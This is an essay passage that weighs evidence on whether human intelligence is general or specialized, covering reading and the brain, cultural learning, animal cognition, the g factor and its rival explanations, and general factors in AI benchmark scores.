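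One reason to believe this is that children learning to read and write make the mistakes we would expect from a visual system that evolved to recognize objects. A leopard is equally dangerous whether it faces left or right, so it makes sense for the visual system to treat an object and its mirror image as the same, but this makes the letters b and d easy to confuse. Young children often write letters backward, and *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* describes how literacy teaches the visual system to tell words and letters from their mirror images.

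The theory also implies that words compete for space with whatever the area would otherwise have recognized, particularly faces. The evidence for this is less clear. Dehaene and his colleagues found that the reading area responded less to faces in people who could read than in people who had never learned. They suggested that literacy might make people slightly worse at recognizing faces. But *The emergence of the visual word form* followed children for almost two years as they learned to read. Their areas for faces, objects and places were already largely established at the age of five or six, and changed very little. Both findings could be right if reading takes up space that faces would have occupied later, without displacing anything already there.

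Neuronal recycling explains how a brain with a fairly fixed layout can acquire a skill that evolution didn't prepare it for. But it also implies that people can learn to read partly because generations of scribes settled on writing that people find readable. In 2006 Mark Changizi and his colleagues found that the shapes in writing systems from around the world, such as T, L and X, occur about as often as the same shapes in natural scenes, where the edges of objects meet. A computer could easily read a script that required readers to tell at a glance whether a large number of dots was odd or even, but no child would learn to read it. Because a script like that wouldn't survive, the skills that people have today make the human brain look more adaptable than it is.

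### What nobody could work out alone

Pinker gives most of the credit to individual reasoning, with language then spreading its results. Cosmides and Tooby have a similar view. They wrote that people can improvise solutions to new problems, even though evolution at first seems able to produce only minds with "general ineptitude or narrow competences". In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply that no one is clever enough to improvise a way of living in even one difficult place.

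They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the average winter temperature is between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of this region made parkas from caribou skins collected in the fall, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To hunt a seal, a man found one of its breathing holes, covered it with snow, placed a bit of down over the opening and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

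Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. All his men died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their canned food, on an island whose main harbor has an Inuit name meaning "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He asked the Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and his crew survived. The comparison isn't perfect, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Still, Franklin's men were almost certainly intelligent enough to hunt seals, but they didn't know how.

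A group can also lose knowledge that it needs. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years, the group had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the kind other Inuit used. They remembered these things and had good reason to want them, but couldn't work out how to make them. They started using them again as soon as visitors from Baffin Island brought them back in about 1862.

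Boyd and his colleagues think that copying makes a group more capable only if people do it selectively. In their mathematical models, people who copy indiscriminately do well at first because they avoid the effort of finding things out themselves. As copying spreads, more people copy others who were themselves copying, and the original discovery is more likely to be out of date. In the end, copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the group is no better adapted than if nobody copied. Copying can improve the group's abilities if people use their own judgment when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't, make small improvements to what they copy, or copy mainly successful people.

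Selective copying can improve a tool that nobody fully understands. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther might copy its thickness, its taper and the way its sinew is tied. Even if only the sinew matters, he will still get a better bow. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish, which protects them from poisoning. They largely agree about which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. Children also seem inclined to copy without understanding. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some unnecessary steps, children tend to repeat every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones.

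The history of the kayak suggests that reasoning and copying both matter. In the early nineteenth century, the Inuit of West Greenland couldn't shoot from their kayaks because the boats veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which didn't help, and then attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and discovered by accident that they worked better there. Boyd and colleagues use the story to show how improvements accumulate through luck and imitation. But Reimer knew what was wrong and deliberately tried to fix it, as Pinker would expect.

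The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that children get from other people even the skills they use to learn from them, such as imitation and working out what someone is thinking. In her view, people inherit stronger versions of abilities that other animals have, including memory and attention to others, and develop the rest through social contact, as they do reading. For example, babies might learn to imitate facial expressions because adults constantly imitate theirs. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues tested about a hundred babies in their first weeks and found no evidence that they could imitate gestures, which fits Heyes's account but contradicts earlier studies. The studies of newborns' expectations about objects are harder to explain on her view, though she is mainly concerned with social abilities.

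### Children without culture, and apes with it

This evidence supports Chollet's claim that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. His example of children who grow up in the wild and never learn to speak is weaker evidence. Most reported cases are old and poorly documented, the children had often suffered hunger or cruelty, and some may have had disabilities before their parents abandoned them.

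Yudkowsky accepts the example but not the conclusion. He points out that the visual cortex doesn't develop normally in an animal that grows up in the dark, but that doesn't mean the instructions for seeing are in the light. Young animals had light throughout evolution, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without it. Human children likewise had other people around them, so their need for company doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from it. It also doesn't show that an engineer would have to build an AI with the same need, since engineers use things that no animal evolved, such as wheels and steel.

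Apes that grow up with people provide the opposite test. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son for nine months. Gua learned some household tasks faster than the boy did but never began to talk. Another couple later raised a chimpanzee called Viki from infancy and tried hard to teach her to speak, but she learned only about four words. An ape's throat isn't suited to speech, but apes that learned signs didn't hold ordinary conversations either. These apes had access to human culture but could learn very little of it.

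People can also create culture where there is little of it. Pinker notes that people can create words and grammar without an established community to learn from. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language came together in new schools, and within a few years they had created a sign language that their teachers didn't know. This is evidence against the idea that children only absorb what adults give them, but it doesn't show that they can do without company, because these children had each other.

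One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports Chollet. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. She wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house because she wouldn't know how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. Her brain would have been much the same as a modern engineer's, so the difference between them lies in what their societies had discovered. The difference between her and a chimpanzee is of another kind, because a good teacher could explain the air conditioner to her but not to a chimpanzee.

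Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet. He takes it as a sign that human brains don't combine efficiently. That is a fair point about group decisions, but Kasparov had learned from centuries of recorded games. People likewise get most of the knowledge behind science and aircraft from those who came before them.

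### Squirrels, chimpanzees and toddlers

Human intelligence might look less general if each animal species turned out to be best at something. Kelly, who thinks minds can't be ranked on one scale, says that squirrels, for example, can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years.

In 1991 Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman let captive gray squirrels bury ten hazelnuts each, and brought the squirrels back up to 12 days later. The squirrels found more nuts where they had buried their own than where other squirrels had buried nuts nearby, so they were using memory and not only smell. The experiment doesn't show that squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of nuts for years, and they usually eat what they bury within a few seasons.

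Kelly's description fits Clark's nutcracker better. This North American bird hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each fall, a few at a time, in thousands of places. In experiments, nutcrackers still found hidden seeds more often than they would have by chance about nine months later. When an experimenter moved the landmarks near the seeds, the birds missed the seeds by the same distance, which shows they were remembering positions rather than smelling the seeds.

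So Kelly is right that an animal can have an extraordinary memory for places, though he chose the wrong animal and exaggerated the time. It is harder to say whether that memory exceeds a human's. Trainee taxi drivers in London learn about 25,000 streets, which usually takes years, but nobody has tested whether people could hide thousands of seeds and find enough of them to live on. The bird surely learns locations faster, but the taxi driver could have spent those years learning law instead.

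The chimpanzee Ayumu seemed to beat people at a more general test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University showed chimpanzees and university students several digits scattered over a touchscreen. White squares then covered the digits, and the participants had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden digits. When five digits appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and the students about 40%.

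Ayumu had practiced much more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice at the task, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. His performance therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people. The comparison involves only two people and one chimpanzee, the best of those in the study. Still, it shows that a trained chimpanzee can match people at a task that no wild chimpanzee faces, so the ability to learn things outside an animal's evolutionary past isn't unique to humans.

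In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues made a broader comparison, giving the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about two thirds of the answers right. In tests about other individuals, such as copying a solution or understanding a pointing finger, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young children have special social abilities, rather than greater intelligence than apes in every way, and that they go on to use these abilities to learn everything else from the people around them.

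Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and others objected that the social tests favored the children. Every experimenter was human, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children also had a parent with them, while the apes were often behind a barrier. The apes came from sanctuaries that take in orphans, so many had lost their mothers early. The physical tests may also have been too crude. In 2012 Vanessa Schmitt and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to baboons and macaques, which have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of them. If the tests can't distinguish monkeys from apes, equal scores for apes and children don't show that they understand the physical world equally well.

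The social difference is probably real, because experiments with puzzle boxes and attempts to raise apes in human homes also support it, but Herrmann's figures may exaggerate it. It may also be a difference of degree. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that researchers have found most of the supposedly unique abilities behind human culture in other species, and suggests that humans have stronger versions of these abilities because humans came to depend more on what others knew.

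### A narrow ability with a wide use

If the main human specialty is learning from others, then people may be general because of how they are specialized. A nutcracker's memory evolved for finding places and is useful for little else. But the ability to copy someone competent works for soaking a root, sewing a boot or integrating a function, because what the learner gains depends on what the other person knows. A child born on King William Island and adopted in Paris would learn what Parisians know instead of what the islanders know about seals.

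People who copy what they don't understand will also copy mistakes, and Boyd and his colleagues argue that this is how harmful customs can spread among otherwise sensible people. Copying also can't produce anything new by itself. Somebody had to try the first rudder on a kayak, and the people who planned Apollo couldn't copy anyone who had been to the Moon. People also have to understand some of what they learn, such as proofs, in order to use it on a new problem.

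Individual brains therefore deserve more credit, relative to culture, than Chollet suggests. Neil Armstrong couldn't have designed his rocket, but he learned calculus, engineering and how to fly several very different kinds of aircraft. He learned them from teachers and books, with a brain that had evolved before calculus, engineering or aircraft existed.

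## Does the g factor show that general intelligence exists?

Psychologists have talked about general intelligence for more than a century, and they usually measure the g factor, a statistic that summarizes how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The g factor seems like an obvious objection to LeCun's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but whether it is a good one depends on how psychologists calculate g and on what produces it.

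### From school marks to a hierarchy of abilities

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the marks of boys at a preparatory school. Boys who did well in classics tended to do well in French, English, mathematics and even music. Later researchers found the same pattern with nearly every mental test, including defining words, repeating digits, imagining a shape turned around and finding a symbol on a crowded page. They call this pattern the positive manifold, because all the correlations are positive.

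A correlation of 0 between two tests means that knowing someone's score on one doesn't help you guess their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, while the other third are below average on it.

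In the 1930s Louis Thurstone argued that the mind has several separate abilities, such as verbal, numerical and spatial ability, and no general one. But these abilities turned out to correlate with each other. In 1993 John Carroll published a new analysis of more than 460 sets of test data and proposed a hierarchy that included both a general ability and separate ones. Psychologists have since merged his hierarchy with work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the combined model with g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory, and the narrow ones include scanning a map or maze quickly.

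The choice of tests makes little difference to g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which g factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

Most of the early evidence came from Western countries, where children go to similar schools and get used to taking tests. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore looked for data from non-Western countries that had not industrialized, and published the results in 2019 as *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*. According to Warne's account in RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), they found 97 usable samples with 50,103 people. In 71 samples, a single factor emerged immediately. The other 26 first produced several factors, but in 23 of these the factors correlated strongly enough to produce a general one. So g appeared in 94 of the 97 samples, and it was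 about as strong as in Western samples. In notes on the paper at Hypothesis (2019), an annotation site, Warne stresses that the study can't show whether some societies have more general ability than others, because a test may work differently in different places.

A smaller study of the same kind, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador. All 55 correlations were positive.

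### How to calculate g from three tests

Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of adults tests of vocabulary, number puzzles and memory for pictures, and finds these correlations:

| | Number puzzles | Picture memory |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Number puzzles | | 0.42 |

She might suppose that each score depends partly on one factor common to all the tests and partly on something specific to that test. The correlation between a test and the common factor is the test's loading. If only the common factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number puzzles and 0.6 for picture memory fit the table, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. She can find the loading for vocabulary by multiplying its two correlations, dividing by the correlation between the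 other two tests and taking the square root, which gives √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores (strictly, of their variance) that the factor accounts for. Here the share is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for number puzzles and 36% for picture memory, or about half on average. Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure for real sets of tests at 40 to 50%. The rest comes from more specific abilities and from luck on the day of the test.

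Three tests provide no real check on the idea of a common factor, because the psychologist has three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. With a fourth test she has four loadings and six correlations. Suppose she adds a test of speed, and its correlations with vocabulary, number puzzles and picture memory are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. She can split the four tests into two pairs in three ways, and multiply the correlations within the pairs each time:

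- Vocabulary with number puzzles, and picture memory with speed: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168.
- Vocabulary with picture memory, and number puzzles with speed: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168.
- Vocabulary with speed, and number puzzles with picture memory: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

If a single factor accounts for everything, the three results should be equal, as they are here. Spearman believed that real scores came close to passing this check and concluded that they had a single common cause. Larger sets of tests usually fail it somewhat, because similar tests, such as two tests of memory, correlate more than g alone would predict. Carroll therefore needed a layer of broad abilities below g.

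### What g predicts

People with higher g tend to stay in education longer, be healthier and do better at work. The link with work is the best studied, and estimates of its strength have fallen a lot. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. They had adjusted the raw figure upward because companies don't hire everyone who applies. If an airline hires only applicants with high scores, its employees will differ little in ability, so ability will seem to matter less than it does among all applicants.

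This adjustment is reasonable in principle, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues had found flaws in how earlier researchers applied it, as they explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Their estimate, published in 2022, was 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only data from this century and arrived at 0.22. When these figures are squared, general ability would account for about 26% of the differences in job performance according to the oldest estimate, 10% according to the 2022 estimate and 5% according to the latest. Structured interviews may now be the best predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists. Some researchers think Sackett and his colleagues corrected too little, but even the lowest estimate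 means that g reflects more than skill at taking tests.

### Using g as a reply

One might reply to LeCun that if the mind were a collection of separate abilities, each built for its own job, people with large vocabularies would have no particular reason to be good at remembering pictures. They usually are good at it, so on this argument the mind must have some general ability that helps with both.

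Writers on AI use this reply less than one might expect. Krakauer observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the research on human tests. The writer Richard Hanania recounts in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that he brought up the debates about g when he and Pinker discussed AI by email. Ilić and Gignac make the argument explicitly, but about language models, writing that a general factor in the models' scores would be evidence that the models have general capabilities and are not just narrow specialists. In 2024, Gignac and a colleague proposed defining AGI as the presence of such a factor in AI systems, whatever their level of ability.

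In a 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but explained that he did not mean g. He regards g as a real quantity that adds up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of its cortex and the speed of its signals. But he says g is "not a mechanism", and compares it to horsepower, which differs from car to car but doesn't explain how a car moves.

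Krakauer makes a similar distinction between psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, and psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. Hardly anyone disputes that the pattern exists. The reply to LeCun depends on the capacity existing too, but psychologists have proposed several explanations of the pattern that don't require a single capacity.

### One cause

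Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy they can apply to any task. Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, thought that people differ in how fast or efficiently their brains work. Others have identified g with a network of frontal and parietal regions, much like the multiple-demand network. In each account, one thing makes a person better or worse at every test.

Even if one of these accounts is right, the cause may not be a general ability to think. Separate modules would all be made of brain cells, so anything that affects cells throughout the brain could affect every module. If signals travel faster in one woman's brain than in another's, all her modules may work better. Malnutrition or lead poisoning in childhood could make all of a person's modules work worse. Scores on different tests would then correlate even if each module handled only its own kind of task.

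### A thousand independent elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could appear without a common cause. He proposed that each test draws on many small elements in the mind, and that different tests draw on some of the same ones. The elements might be habits, bits of knowledge or connections between brain cells.

Suppose the mind has 1,000 of these elements. Each one is stronger in some people than in others, but having one strong element doesn't make a person any likelier to have another. A test score is the total strength of the elements the test uses. The vocabulary test uses 640 elements picked at random, the number puzzles use 490 and the picture memory test uses 360. The correlation between vocabulary and number puzzles follows in four steps:

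1. The vocabulary test uses 64% of all the elements, so on average it uses 64% of the 490 elements in the number puzzles. The two tests therefore have about 314 elements in common.
2. Elements that only one test uses can't make the two scores rise and fall together. The scores' covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is therefore 314, if we take the variance of one element as the unit.
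3. The variance of a total of independent elements is the number of elements, so the variances of the two scores are 640 and 490.
4. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. This gives 314 / √(640 × 490) = 314 / 560 = 0.56.

More generally, if there are N elements and two tests independently draw on shares p and q of them, the expected correlation is

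pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

The same formula gives 0.48 for vocabulary and picture memory, and 0.42 for number puzzles and picture memory. These match the correlations in the psychologist's table. She can't tell from the scores alone whether the three tests share a single cause or draw on a thousand unrelated elements. Adding the test of speed wouldn't help, because if it used 250 of the elements, the scores would pass Spearman's check perfectly.

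A person's g in this model is the total strength of all her elements. The vocabulary test uses 64% of them, so its correlation with the total is √0.64, or 0.8, the same as its loading. But the total doesn't cause anything, just as a family's total wealth isn't another possession besides the house and the car.

Thomson's model has no general mechanism, but it doesn't support strict modularity either. In the model, vocabulary and picture memory share about 230 elements. If a completely separate module handled each kind of problem, each test would use only its own elements, and all the correlations between tests would be zero.

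### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities might start out unrelated in early childhood and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a large vocabulary can help a child understand arithmetic lessons, and good reasoning can help a child guess what a new word means.

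In a simple version with two abilities, each would reach a certain level without help, and gains a quarter of a point for every point of the other. If x and y are the final levels of vocabulary and reasoning, and a and b are the levels they would reach without help, then

x = a + y/4 and y = b + x/4.

A child with 75 for both a and b will end up at 100 in both abilities. A child with 90 for a and 75 for b will end up at 116 in vocabulary and 104 in reasoning, so her gift for words has also improved her reasoning. If a and b are unrelated across a large group of children and vary by the same amount, the final levels will have a correlation of 0.47, about the same as between real tests, although no single cause raises both.

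In 2017 Rogier Kievit and his colleagues reported some support for mutualism. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice and found that those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. But if abilities gradually become connected as children grow, the general factor should be weak in small children and stronger later. In 2014 Gignac compared age groups from two-year-olds upward and found that the general factor was about as strong in the youngest as in adults. Mutualism may therefore contribute to the positive manifold without being the main reason for it.

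### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, but they don't think the overlap is random. A word puzzle and a spatial puzzle use different specialized processes, but both need processes that control attention and keep information in mind. So many tasks use these executive processes that people's differences in them affect almost every score.

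Kovacs and Conway also argue that a strength in one process can't always make up for a weakness in another. A boy who is excellent at arithmetic will still get a word problem wrong if he loses track of the question halfway through. He will lose marks in geometry and reading comprehension for the same reason. This could explain why some researchers have found higher correlations between tests among people with low scores, since poor attention would hold them back in everything. It also explains why tests of fluid reasoning, which rely heavily on attention and memory, tend to have high loadings on g.

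Kovacs and Conway deny that g is a single ability, but their theory leaves a large role for processes that people use in many kinds of task. The theory fits well with the evidence of a shared network from brain scans and brain injuries. Unlike g, that evidence comes partly from studying what happens within a single person's brain.

### Differences between people

All these explanations are about why some people score higher than others, whereas the claim that human intelligence is specialized is about what people in general can and can't do. An ability that everyone has equally, or that no one has, doesn't affect g.

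Nearly all children learn to speak. If everyone did so equally well, they would all get the same score on a speaking test, and adding that test wouldn't change g. Nobody can tell at a glance whether the number of dots in a crowd of several hundred is odd or even. Everyone would have to guess on a test of this, so the scores wouldn't correlate with anything. Adding a thousand more tests that nobody can do would greatly lengthen the list of known human limits, but g would stay the same.

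A group of very narrow machines can have a strong general factor. Suppose someone times a hundred pocket calculators at addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and some have weak batteries that slow them down. Those calculators will be slow at all four, so the times will correlate strongly and one factor will account for most of the differences, even though a calculator can only do arithmetic. But a hundred identical robots that could each learn any job would have no general factor, because there would be no differences between them.

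The g factor therefore neither refutes nor supports the view of Kelly, Chollet and LeCun that human intelligence is specialized. Several explanations of the g factor involve no general ability, but even these don't support that view. Thomson's thousand elements, for example, could belong to a mind that learns almost anything or to one that learns very little.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

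The positive manifold is evidence against one kind of specialization, in which abilities are fully independent. The best-known theory of this kind comes from Howard Gardner, whose *Frames of Mind* (1983) described seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. Gardner relied less on test scores than on cases in which one ability seemed separate from the others, such as musical prodigies or people who lost one ability after a brain injury but kept the rest.

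Verbal, numerical and spatial test scores correlate in nearly every sample studied, so knowing how well someone uses language helps predict how well they deal with numbers or shapes. It would not help if Gardner's eight intelligences were independent. In 2006 Beth Visser and her colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight and found a large general factor, g. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding others loaded substantially on g, while the bodily, musical and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. In most cases, the two tests of the same intelligence also shared something that g did not explain. Gardner objected that such tests rely too much on language and logic to measure the other intelligences fairly.

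Gardner's objection has some force for music and movement, which ordinary intelligence tests leave out, but it can't explain why language, logic and spatial ability correlate with each other. The results fit Carroll's hierarchy better than eight separate intelligences. People have distinct abilities, as Gardner said, but many of them are related.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, citing Gardner, question whether general intelligence is a single real phenomenon. They point out that seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and they doubt that this and solving verbal puzzles are parts of one ability. A correlation between the two wouldn't show that they are, since vocabulary and picture memory correlate in Thomson's model without forming one ability.

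Most people who call human intelligence specialized do not need Gardner's stronger claim that different abilities are independent, because specialized abilities can still be correlated. Hearts and lungs are specialized organs, but people with healthy hearts tend to have healthy lungs, partly because the same habits and illnesses affect both.

### General factors in animals

In 2003 Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through mazes and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38% of the differences in their performance. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

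Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that general intelligence probably exists in animals such as rodents and primates, and that it can exist alongside specialized modules. They also warned that a skill an animal has learned may look like an inborn module, since practice can make it fast and automatic.

The journal printed their article with replies from other researchers. In one reply, David Shuker, Louise Barrett and their colleagues objected that you can't tell from a pattern in scores whether the processes behind it are general or specialized. They called general intelligence a statistical abstraction and denied that it could explain how minds evolved. Their objection is strong because a general factor doesn't prove that a species can learn a wide range of things. If it did, laboratory mice would qualify as well as people,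 since they also show a general factor. For the same reason, g can't settle how specialized people are.

The pattern is also much weaker in animals than in people. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and his colleagues combined 555 correlations from studies of animals and found an average of 0.185. Intelligence may be more general in people, but chance variation in test scores can also weaken correlations, even between closely related abilities. Tests of animals often have few trials, and a bird may do badly because it is frightened or not hungry.

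### General factors in AI models

Researchers can do the same analysis on AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker. In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 language models. Many of these were slight variations on other models, so they kept only 591 for their main analysis. The correlations between 12 tests averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, more than it does in people.

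This doesn't necessarily mean that models have more general minds. None of the tests involved images or spatial problems, so they may have been more alike than a typical set of human tests. But Ilić and Gignac pointed out that even the verbal tests in a standard human set correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They also thought the factor might mostly reflect what the models learned from their training data, so they called it "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence.

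Later studies with other models and tests have mostly agreed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks exists only because AI keeps improving. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, a psychologist who tested toddlers and adults together would find a very strong general factor, because the adults would be better at everything.

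Krakauer tried to correct for this. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the differences. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the average improvement over time, so progress over time clearly isn't the whole explanation. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 40 to 50% for people, because Krakauer's method also counts some of what is specific to each test. In the example with three human tests, his method would give 66%, compared with 50% from the loadings.

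He also found signs that models are becoming more specialized. One component accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 on four benchmarks, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer says his results are provisional.

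Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses two possible reasons for a general factor in models. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance across those tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Similarly, if a school gave some pupils extra lessons in every subject, their marks would rise in all of them, even if nothing they learned in one subject helped in the others.

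Epoch AI's data offer slight evidence for the contingent world. One component accounted for about half of the differences between models. A much weaker second component separated models that were good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced math from models with the opposite strengths. The first group consisted mainly of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on long computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at math.

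The most useful comparison puts people and models in the same analysis, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* did in August 2026. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles like those in ARC but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. On one set of four-choice science questions, capable people without special training scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. No single scale could put people and models in the right order on both kinds of test, so the index uses four. The exact scales are uncertain because only 6% of the desired scores were available and the analysis needed added assumptions to reach a single answer, but the opposite strengths of people and models also appear in the raw scores. A general factor that works well for comparing people with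 people, or models with models, can fail when used to compare people with models.

### A definition of AGI based on human tests

The g factor can't show how general people are, but the research behind it has produced a detailed classification of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) uses this classification to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the model that grew out of Carroll's work, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and adapts human tests to measure each one. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

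Under this definition, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are from October 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that human intelligence is "not a monolithic capability" and consists of many distinct abilities that evolution has refined. Kelly could agree with that description. Hendrycks and colleagues still call the combination general because it lets people adapt to so many situations. A perfect score would therefore show that a machine had the main human mental abilities, but not what share of all possible abilities those are. The list of human abilities is also incomplete, because it leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement.

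It is also uncertain whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that long experience with human test-takers can't answer. How well a person repeats a list of digits partly predicts how she will do on other tests, because human abilities correlate, but GPT-5's excellent mathematics did not predict its long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember anything new, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

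## If human intelligence is specialized, is there nothing general to scale up?

Even if Kelly, Chollet and LeCun are right that human intelligence is specialized, a fact about one species doesn't show that no one could build a superintelligent machine. A critic would need a further claim that doesn't follow from human specialization alone, such as that no mind can be broader than a human one, that engineers can't build a general mind without a natural one to copy, or that a broad machine would always lose to narrow ones.

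### From one species to every possible mind

If humans aren't an example of general intelligence, nobody had an example before trying to build one. That is a reason for caution, but only weak evidence that general intelligence can't exist. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), imagines a nineteenth-century skeptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The skeptic asks what single power could do all these things, and why anyone would want them in one machine. His doubts were reasonable, because nearly every machine he had seen did only one job, but he was wrong, since one computer can do all of these things.

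Pinker answers with the example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people in the 1960s expected. Nobody has built one because they would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. A mind broader than ours could prove just as impractical, or it could prove feasible and useful, as the computer did. Knowing that people are specialized doesn't tell us which.

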